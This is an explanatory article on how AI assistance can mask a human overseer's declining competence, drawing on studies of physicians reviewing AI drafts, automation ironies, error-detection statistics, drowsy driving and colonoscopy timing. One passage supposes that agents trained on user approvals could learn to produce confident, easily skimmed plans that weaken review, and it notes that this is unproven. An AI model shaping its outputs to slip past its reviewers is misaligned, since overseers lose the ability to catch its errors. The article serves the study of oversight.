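# When AI assistance hides that the human overseer is no longer competent

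## What human oversight assumes about the overseer

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person, the overseer, who can correct or stop it. Hospitals, welfare agencies and companies that test self-driving cars rely on it to catch the system's errors, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. Safety plans tend to assume that the overseer is always trained, awake and paying attention. But people get tired, fall ill, lose interest and forget, and an AI system that does most of the work well can keep the results looking normal while that happens.

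When family doctors use generative AI to answer patients' messages, the system drafts each reply, and the doctor reads it, edits it if necessary and sends it. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to the PCMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged, as the medical reference service epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. Together, these figures imply that some physicians edited a draft but left its error in. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

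Review can work much better than that. *For the record*, a review article on automated clinical note-taking, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. So the value of a human check varies a great deal. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, describes the clinician who reviews AI output as the "final filter", and warns that this arrangement depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which people are not always.

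A physician's click on "send" protects the patient only if she has the patient's record in front of her and can change the message. She must also know enough medicine to see when the advice is wrong, be alert enough to take in what she reads, and actually read it. A clinic can largely settle access to the record and the editing tools when it installs the software, but the physician's knowledge, alertness, and care in reading can change over the years or between afternoon and early morning.

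### In the loop and on the loop

The physician is a human in the loop because the reply does not go out until she acts. A safety driver in a self-driving test car is a human on the loop. The car drives itself, and the driver monitors it and can take over.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop if no output takes effect until they act, and on the loop if outputs take effect unless they intervene. On a well-known scale of automation levels, the boundary falls between level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and level 6, where it gives the human a limited time to veto before going ahead. One person can hold both positions at once, for instance in a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route.

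The two positions fail differently. If a physician falls asleep at her desk, she sends nothing and unanswered messages pile up. A sleeping safety driver doesn't affect how the car drives until she has to intervene. A physician who is only drowsy, though, can keep clicking to approve messages. According to Baum and Laux, someone who has to approve every decision and does so without judgement is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. Their definition requires an overseer to be prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene.

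*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, identifies as flawed the assumption that human operators "are able to do the task". One example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, who was supposed to monitor the car and intervene if needed, was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that the distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure her oversight.

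### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, tried to work out exactly when a person in such a role reduces risk. They come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, and they propose four conditions. An overseer is effective if and only if all four hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work provides none.
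- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore morally responsible and also intends to do the job. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

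Self-control is the condition that most clearly concerns the person at the moment of review, whereas causal power comes mostly from the system and the organisation. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer can lose self-control through severe sleep loss, the influence of substances, an active seizure, or a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes the condition as not being fatigued or drunk.

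Epistemic access and fitting intentions also depend partly on the overseer's circumstances at the time. A good display and good training give an overseer access to the facts, but exhaustion can take it away. Pressure from management can weaken fitting intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used automated data matching to issue debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the notices, yet many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume.

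Sterz and colleagues also identify which factors help or hinder each condition. Exhaustion hinders epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, while motivation helps all three. Expertise in the subject helps only causal power and epistemic access, so an employer who verifies an overseer's expertise does not learn whether she has self-control or will make the effort.

### Skill, state and engagement

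Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their four conditions because it overlaps with them, since a competent overseer already knows what to do and is able to do it. Competence is still the more useful concept for working out why an overseer missed an error, provided it means a present ability to catch and correct errors. In that sense, it has three parts. Skill is the knowledge and practice needed to recognise an error and correct it. State is the overseer's fitness at that moment, meaning alertness, health and sobriety. Engagement is whether the overseer actually examines the work. If one part is missing entirely, the others cannot make up for it.

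Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, but they start from signal detection, treating monitoring as gathering cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. They list attentional, motivational and training deficits among the human reasons for not noticing cues. These match state, engagement and skill only roughly, since attention lapses from boredom as well as from lack of sleep.

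A hypothetical case shows how the division is useful. Suppose an AI draft recommends an over-the-counter painkiller to a patient whose record mentions a kidney disease that makes the drug dangerous for her. Three people each review the draft and approve it: a doctor at the end of a night shift, an expert who has approved several hundred good drafts this month and has begun to skim, and a supervisor who moved into management years ago and has not treated a patient since.

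The night doctor would catch the error if she slept and then saw the draft again. The expert would find it in a minute if he were told that one of today's drafts contains a mistake. Neither remedy would help the supervisor, who can be rested and reading closely and still not connect the painkiller with the kidneys. He needs to practise medicine again. An inquiry that looked only at the missed error and recommended more training would help only the supervisor.

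In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the night doctor has lost self-control and the supervisor lacks epistemic access. The expert is harder to classify. People who monitor a reliable system can develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness", and Sterz and colleagues leave open whether that is a failure of self-control or of intentions. This is a good reason to treat engagement separately.

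Some field evidence suggests that even skilled overseers can struggle to stay engaged. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and students on a statistics course. All eight had the expertise to tutor the course, but they disliked the repetitiveness and remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The study examined how the tutors experienced the work and does not report how many of the assistant's errors they missed.

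Real cases will often mix the three parts. A tired expert is probably quicker to skim, and a rusty one has to work harder at every decision.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The night doctor would be tired with or without an AI system, but automation can cause the expert's boredom and the supervisor's rustiness. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about conventional automatic control in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

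Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". A designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, typically watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge then describes "a more serious irony". The plant installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator must now check that the controller is doing the job well.

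She argues that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, consider more dimensions and apply more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot verify the computer's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not adequate for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for accepting one and rejecting another.

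Long periods of monitoring also erode operators' skills and strain their attention. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators take over when something has probably gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual, and their clumsy corrections add to their workload. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people can keep watching a source for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

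How far this carries over to AI depends on the task. A physician reviewing a drafted message can compare it with the record line by line, so her task is difficult but possible. But someone who reviews an AI system's judgement on questions where it outperforms her, with no independent way to check the answer, is in the position Bainbridge described. Bainbridge's points about practice and attention do not depend on the kind of machine. Baum and Laux apply them to AI, arguing that a human on the loop must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

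### What a certificate shows

Employers usually cite a licence, a certificate or a job title as evidence that an overseer is competent. The AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

Passing an exam shows that someone was competent on the day they took it. Bainbridge asks her readers to consider a subject they passed an exam in at school and have not thought about since. Job titles can outlast ability in the same way. She describes workers whose job had shrunk to monitoring and who insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status the work no longer justified. How fast skills fade under AI assistance is an empirical question, but an overseer's state and engagement can change within a single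 shift, which is faster than any licence is renewed.

A certificate is still decent evidence of one part of an overseer's competence when it was awarded. Sterz and colleagues point out that a physician with long experience of a disease is more likely to notice a system's wrong diagnosis than one with little.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers more than credentials. Besides an updated matrix of the competences each role requires, it lists measures related to operators' skill, engagement and state. For skill, it lists periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's support. For engagement, it lists rotation between tasks and the regular insertion of simulated anomalies. For the operator's state, it lists a cap on the workload per shift and "cool-down" periods for people who make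 high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It includes no check of whether an operator is fit to work on a given day.

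## How assistance can hide a failing overseer

If nobody tests whether an overseer is fit to work today, the people around her must rely on signs they happen to see, such as an error that got through, a muddled note or a test car that wanders in its lane. Masking occurs when assistance removes or weakens the signs that her competence has fallen. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the system works as its makers hoped.

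*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, uses the word slightly differently, to mean mistaking plausible output for proof of lasting capability. In that account the mistake comes first, and human ability erodes later because organisations act on it. But an overseer's competence can also fall first, for reasons unrelated to the software, such as being kept awake all night by a baby.

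### Compensation, causation and automation bias

Masking is easy to confuse with compensation, where the system makes up for the person's weakness. Compensation is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better than people alone by a medium to large margin, but worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

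AI assistance can itself make a person less competent. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results in the short term, but they then did worse without it and gave up more readily.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that one form of AI help made people more accurate when the AI was right but gave them no meaningful benefit when it was wrong, which fits this bias. The researchers attribute the pattern to overreliance, although a lack of benefit is weaker evidence of overreliance than a drop in accuracy would be.

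Any of the four can occur without the other three. Suppose a doctor who has slept badly types ten times the correct dose, and the prescribing software blocks the order and alerts the pharmacist. The software makes up for her lapse but also exposes it, so this is compensation alone. Liu and colleagues' trials show causation alone, because once the AI was gone, nothing made up for the participants' loss and the researchers could see it in the scores.

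In a case of automation bias alone, a radiologist might accept a wrong AI reading of a scan that she would have read correctly by herself. Her own ability is intact, but the AI has made the result worse, and the mistake is visible enough that a colleague finds it the next morning.

AI assistance can mask an overseer's decline without causing it or affecting his decisions. For example, a supervisor in the early stages of dementia might run his incident reports through a language model that tidies the sentences but leaves his conclusions unchanged. His colleagues would no longer see the jumbled paragraphs that would have worried them.

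### Good joint results

When AI assistance compensates for an overseer's decline, it often masks the decline too, because most organisations watch for bad results as a sign of trouble. How much the decline still shows in the joint results depends on how often the system errs.

Suppose an overseer reviews every output of a system. A final result can be wrong because the system made an error and the overseer missed it, or because the system was right and the overseer wrongly changed its output. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of its errors that the overseer detects and corrects), and *f* the rate at which she wrongly overturns correct outputs. Missed errors then make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and wrongly overturned outputs make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding them gives:

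joint error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Yin, Su and Li (2026) use the same expression in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* for the case where *f* is zero. They write it as the accuracy 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the probability that the person corrects an error.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system errs in 1% of cases and its overseer never changes a correct output to a wrong one. If she catches 80% of the system's errors, the joint error rate is 0.2%. If she catches only 50%, it is 0.5%. The share of correct results has then slipped only from 99.8% to 99.5%, even though she misses more than twice as many errors.

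The table shows how many cases an employer would have to check in each of two periods to detect such a change. It uses the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of finding the change if it is real.

| What the employer measures | Error rate before | Error rate after | Fully checked cases needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint results, system wrong in 1% of cases | 0.2% | 0.5% | about 6,100 |
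| Joint results, system wrong in 0.1% of cases | 0.02% | 0.05% | about 61,000 |
| The person's unaided results | 10% | 25% | about 100 |

The samples must be this large because the catch rate can be measured only on cases the system gets wrong. In each period of 6,100 cases, the system makes about 61 errors. The overseer misses about 12 of them in the first period and 30 in the second. A clinic that fully checked 50 cases a month would need ten years to complete one period. With the unaided comparison, each period would take two months.

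These figures assume that cases are independent, that their mix and the system's error rate stay constant, that the checker always knows the right answer, and that the overseer is equally likely to catch any error. The last row is a separate illustration, since a person whose catch rate falls from 80% to 50% would not necessarily fall from 90% to 75% accuracy when working alone. A complete collapse is easier to find than a partial one. If the catch rate fell from 80% to zero, about 1,500 cases per period would be enough to detect it. Organisations can also discover a problem without counting errors, because one serious miss can start an investigation that reveals how the overseer had been working.

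Relaxing the assumptions can make the problem worse. Suppose a software update cuts the system's error rate from 1% to 0.4% in the same month that the overseer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. The joint error is 0.2% before and after, so no amount of checking final results would reveal either change. Or suppose the overseer catches 80% of the system's errors but also wrongly overturns 1% of its correct outputs. The joint error is then about 1.2%, and it would fall to 1% if she stopped reading and approved everything.

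In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI outperformed human raters by about 19 percentage points, and the best method of combining the two reached 69.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points above the AI alone. With a gain this small, the team's accuracy would hardly change if the people stopped contributing.

The counting problem also arises in surgery, without any automation. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, examined the death rates that the UK publishes for individual surgeons. Nationally, 3% of patients died within 90 days of colon cancer surgery, and the median surgeon had performed 55 of these operations in three years. With that caseload, the figures would flag only about one in five surgeons whose true death rate was three times the national one. In thyroid surgery, where deaths are much rarer, a surgeon would probably perform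 too few operations in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting a rate five times the average. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a normal death rate is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. An overseer's incompetence is probably even harder to detect from results, because her skill affects them only when the system errs or when she changes something that was right.

Rarer errors also weaken the overseer's incentive to check. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort from a person who is indifferent to risk grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, so halving the AI's error rate doubles this minimum. Other pay schemes based only on accuracy may slow the growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which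 describes related work by the school's professors Bastani and Cachon, adds that an organisation may reasonably prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues instead propose paying people for catching deliberately inserted errors.

### Estimating a person's skill from joint results

An employer that stores the system's original outputs as well as the final results can see which outputs the overseer changed. Statistical methods might then separate her contribution from the system's.

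*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a test of whether human decisions contain information that an algorithm lacks. The researchers applied it to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and found strong evidence that the physicians used valuable information that a standard risk score did not capture. The test can help decide whether to keep experts involved at all, but it doesn't measure a particular doctor's current competence. It can't distinguish a skilled doctor who rightly agrees with an accurate system from a colleague who approves everything, because neither adds information by agreeing.

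In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested how well assisted results predict unaided ones. They gave 124 people logic puzzles in three phases, and some of them could get AI help in the middle phase only. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a few points. The researchers then used everyone's performance in the middle phase to predict their final, unaided performance. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute for people who had used the AI, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. The overestimate is about 6% of the AI users' average final score, so assisted results in this experiment were somewhat misleading but still informative. The simulated AI was always right, so the participants never had to catch an error.

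Wu and colleagues also built a Bayesian model that treats skill as a hidden quantity and infers it from accuracy and speed in the two unaided phases. From the assisted phase, the model uses only the share of time each person spent working independently. A larger share predicted larger gains in skill. The number of requests for help did not predict gains, so it is risky to judge people's skill by how often they use the system.

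The joint results of a person and an AI are hard to interpret. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate people's ability alone and their ability with AI, and found that these were statistically distinct traits. An employer who ranks staff by joint results may therefore be ranking them partly on how well they work with the AI.

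*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a team's accuracy depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and how much weight she gives it. In one set of results, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points even though workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would. A change in a team's accuracy could therefore come from the person's skill, her trust in the AI, or the evidence each has. To tell which of these has changed, an employer needs to see some of the person's unaided work, or results on cases with known errors, as well as the team's accuracy.

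### Behaviour that the machine takes over

People also show signs of failing in how they work, often before anything goes wrong. The best-studied example is driving. *Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors*, a review of the field, explains that drowsy drivers make fewer of the small steering corrections, between half a degree and five degrees, that keep a car in position. Researchers also measure how much the car's position in the lane varies.

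*The detection of drowsiness using a driver monitoring system* (2019) shows how informative these signs can be. Twenty people drove a simulator for about four hours between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., while an observer rated their drowsiness from video of their faces. A model that used only steering and lane position sorted the drivers into three levels of drowsiness with about 95% accuracy during training, against 99% for a model that used a camera pointed at the driver. The researchers caution that such figures can be misleadingly high, and they had only two drivers left for a separate test, in which the camera again did better. A lane-keeping system steers just as smoothly when the driver is half asleep, and the researchers note that the signals from the vehicle become unavailable once automation is engaged.

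Automated driving can also cause the drowsiness that it hides. Zhou, Alsaid and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability*, cite a study of 60 people in which drivers of an automated car showed facial signs of fatigue 5 to 25 minutes earlier than sleep-deprived people driving manually. Showing that automation causes fatigue requires different evidence from showing that it hides fatigue. The facial signs are evidence that the drivers were tired, and the loss of steering signals is evidence that their fatigue can no longer be detected from how the car is driven.

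This research concerns conventional automation and simulators, but the loss of steering signals also applies to cars driven by AI, because it depends only on who is steering. It is less certain that the same problem extends to office work. An assistant that remembers deadlines and fills in forms could plausibly hide a person's forgetfulness, but office work has no signal of forgetfulness as well understood as steering.

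### Approvals and polished notes

In office work, people judge whether an overseer is still competent mostly from records, and approvals are particularly uninformative records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, must approve one action after another until they stop paying close attention. An alert overseer might question a plan that a tired one approves at once, but if the plan is sound, both end up approving it, and a log that stores only the decision contains the same entry for each.

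Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat these approvals as evidence of success and train the system on them. The system could then learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken review further. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this feedback loop has happened.

A finished medical note can be as hard to interpret as a click of approval when judging how carefully a doctor checked the draft. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK family doctors, including 141 who used AI to draft notes from their consultations. Of these users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the notes, while 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. The doctors who rarely make corrections may have better software, simpler consultations or a habit of not reading closely, and a finished note does not show which. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians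 took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, but a doctor who signs after five seconds can leave an equally tidy note.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an actual error of this kind. One of 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the invented procedures, but the least experienced left them in. A single error cannot establish anyone's catch rate, but the resulting note recorded treatment the patient never received in the same form as real treatment. Omissions were also a poor guide to who had reviewed carefully, because the same physicians left out the items missing from the AI drafts 58% of the time when they wrote their notes by hand.

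Fluent writing can affect both the overseer and the people who supervise her. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a draft that reads as if a clinician wrote it may discourage the clinician from scrutinising it. Masking begins when a supervisor reads the finished note and takes its clarity as a sign that the clinician is thinking clearly.

The job market gives some idea of how quickly writing can lose its value as a signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a freelance platform that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Applicants with access to the tool tailored their letters more closely to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) modelled what would happen if written applications revealed nothing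 about ability. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

These findings concern strangers applying for work, and a supervisor who has known an overseer for years has much more evidence to judge by. But the findings suggest that people stop relying on a sign of competence once they realise that a machine can produce it. A hospital that still judges its doctors by the clarity of their notes may not yet have realised that a machine can write clear notes.

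### What the masking argument has to establish

The claim that assistance is hiding a failing overseer combines four premises, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The overseer's competence has fallen. This requires a comparison of her present catch rate or unaided performance with what it used to be, or a direct measure of her state, such as alertness.
2. Without the assistance, other people would have noticed. This requires evidence of how colleagues or managers discovered failing overseers before the system arrived.
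3. The assistance removes or weakens the signs they would have noticed. This requires measuring the same signs with and without assistance, in people whose competence has fallen equally far.
4. No other sign takes their place. This requires knowing what supervisors now look at, and whether they act on it.

The first premise doesn't require AI to have caused the overseer's decline, since people also get tired and fall ill. Whether AI causes such a decline in professionals is still disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

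The second premise is open to question. If published death rates almost never identify a poor surgeon, then a tool that keeps those rates steady hides very little that anyone would have seen. Harrison and colleagues also point out that a poor performer may be hard to identify when coworkers make up for him. Any masking by AI therefore has to be compared with the concealment that already happens among people.

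The evidence for the third premise is strongest in driving, because the sign of a failing driver is well defined and the car clearly controls it once assistance is on. The evidence is more indirect for written work.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, because performance assessments that used to show competence begin to show decline. This is a fair objection where trainees retake the assessments without AI. Software can also create new signs, such as a record of how long a doctor had a draft open. Whether masking persists therefore depends on the workplace as well as the technology.

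Researchers could test most of this argument by having the same overseers work both rested and short of sleep, with and without AI assistance, and measuring their catch rates. They would then give supervisors the records, without saying which shifts were which, and ask them to identify the tired ones. If assistance masks fatigue, supervisors should be worse at spotting the tired shifts when overseers had assistance, even if their catch rates fell just as far. Hospitals could approximate part of this experiment by comparing colonoscopies from early and late in the day, with and without AI.

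## Fatigue that assistance conceals

Fatigue comes and goes within a day, so researchers can observe the same doctor both fresh and tired. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), follows the UN's civil aviation agency in defining fatigue as a reduced capacity for mental or physical work caused by too little sleep, too many hours awake, the phase of the body clock, or workload. Tired people work more slowly and less accurately, react late and have lapses of attention. They also become worse at assessing risk, which is a serious weakness in an overseer who must decide when to step in.

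These causes follow different timetables. Sleep loss carries over from previous nights, and nearly a third of Americans sleep six hours or less, according to *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021). The body clock has a daily rhythm. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that people generally do better on laboratory tests as the day goes on and worse at night, perhaps with a dip after lunch.

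Working for a long time can tire people at any hour. Psychologists began studying this after noticing that radar operators detected fewer enemy ships and aircraft the longer they watched the screen, an effect called the vigilance decrement. If a doctor misses more at noon than at 9 a.m., the morning's work is a more likely cause than her body clock, which should be making her more alert.

### Radiologists after a day's reading

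Radiologists search images for abnormalities that most patients do not have, much as an overseer searches mostly correct output for errors. The studies that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review did not test AI assistance, so they give an idea of how fatigue affects a person working without it.

In one experiment, 20 radiologists and 20 trainees looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day of ordinary clinical work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a similar experiment with chest scans, the trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, while the experienced radiologists showed no such drop. The drop was larger after night work, with twelve radiologists, some of them trainees, scoring 0.926 during the day and 0.806 on the morning after an overnight shift.

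Hospital records show a similar pattern. Researchers compared preliminary reports on about 8,000 images, written by ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours, with the final reports. They found major discrepancies in 2% of the reports from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of those from earlier. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies on longer shifts and towards the end of shifts.

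A trial of breast screening in England, with more than a million women, found no such effect over a shorter stretch of work. Two readers examined each mammogram, in batches of about 35. Half of the pairs read the batch in the same order, so any loss of attention would have affected both readers at the end. In the other half, one reader worked backwards, so the two would be at their weakest on different patients. If attention faded within a batch, reversing the order should have caught more cancers, but it made no difference.

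These results are compatible if a batch of mammograms is too short to tire an experienced reader much, while a day's work lowers accuracy by a few points, mainly among trainees, and a night's work by many more. But the tasks differed, and the experiments on a day's work did not test whether the readers who felt most tired were also the least accurate.

### Late colonoscopies in Wuhan

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and examines the lining while drawing the camera back out. She is looking for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which each additional percentage point in this rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing between examinations.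 The rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas the doctor finds, because nobody knows how many she missed. It can stand in for that share only when the groups of patients being compared have about the same number of adenomas to find.

Lu and colleagues pooled 1,780 colonoscopy patients from two randomised trials that Renmin Hospital in Wuhan ran in 2019 and 2020. The trials tested two deep-learning systems. A detection system marks suspected polyps on the screen, which helps doctors notice polyps already in view. A quality monitor times the withdrawal, tracks its speed and warns the doctor when the instrument has slipped and left a stretch of bowel unseen, which helps with polyps that would otherwise stay out of view. Doctors used one system for some patients, both for others, and neither for 620.

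The researchers called an examination early if it ended between 8 and 11 a.m. or between 1 and 3 p.m., and late if it ended between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. or between 3 and 5 p.m. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 13.73% of early patients and 5.70% of late ones. With one or both kinds of AI, the rates were 22.95% and 22.06%. Unaided doctors did worst in the last hour of each session, finding adenomas in 2 of 67 patients between noon and 1 p.m. and in none of 54 between 4 and 5 p.m.

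The decline without AI was statistically significant but based on few cases, since doctors found an adenoma in only 15 of that group's late-session patients. Evidence of masking depends on the difference between the trends with and without AI. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that AI's larger benefit in late sessions is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02).

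It is less clear that fatigue caused the decline. Lu and colleagues did not measure how tired the doctors were. They inferred it from the time of day, and the trials had randomised patients to AI or no AI, not to a time of day. Patients seen later in the day were slightly younger and less often there for routine screening, so they may have had fewer adenomas to find. The analysis adjusted for these differences, as well as for the doctor's experience, the cleanliness of the bowel and the time spent withdrawing the scope.

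The decline came at the end of both the morning and the afternoon, which suggests that the length of the session mattered more than the body clock. Lu and colleagues also cite studies in which detection held steady when doctors worked three-hour shifts or saw fewer patients in each block. Fatigue could explain both findings, but so could haste. A doctor running late before lunch may hurry without being tired, and having fewer patients would relieve that pressure too.

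The average for all the AI patients also hides a difference between the systems. With the detection system alone, the rate fell from 25.30% in early sessions to 14.71% in late ones. With the quality monitor alone, it barely changed (19.48% and 20.00%), and with both systems it rose from 27.81% to 35.35%. The fall with detection alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it was large and that group had only 268 patients. The claim that AI removes the late decline therefore depends mainly on the results with the quality monitor.

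A detection system can find a polyp that the doctor has overlooked, but it doesn't improve her own search. A quality monitor changes how she searches by making her slow down and go back. Although the patient benefits either way, if a tired doctor tends to rush, the monitor also removes a sign of fatigue that a nurse in the room might have noticed.

### The opposite pattern in Montreal

Three years later, a study in Montreal seemed to find the reverse. In the conference abstract *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their position in the doctor's daily list. Doctors without AI found adenomas in 39.4% of the first three patients and 40.9% of the fourth to seventh. For doctors with an AI detection system, the rate fell from 49.9% in the first three patients to 39.9% in the fourth to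 seventh.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing many of them. This differs from tiredness, since a wide-awake doctor can also learn to ignore alerts. The abstract reports no direct measure of how doctors responded to the alerts, so this explanation is a guess based on the pattern of results.

*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reports a Danish trial of 795 patients at four centres that switched between AI and no AI every two weeks. The adenoma detection rate did not change significantly between morning and afternoon in either group.

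| Place and assistance | Detection rate, early | Detection rate, late |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, none | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, detection system | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan, quality monitor | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Wuhan, both systems | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| Montreal, none | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, detection system | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Denmark, none | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| Denmark, detection system | 57.7% | 61.9% |

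In Wuhan, "early" and "late" refer to the part of a half-day session; in Montreal, to the position in the doctor's list; and in Denmark, to before or after noon.

Splitting the Wuhan results by system removes much of the contradiction. In both Wuhan and Montreal, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell by about ten percentage points late in the day when the doctors had only a detection system. The split does not explain why unaided doctors' detection rates fell in Wuhan but not in Montreal or Denmark.

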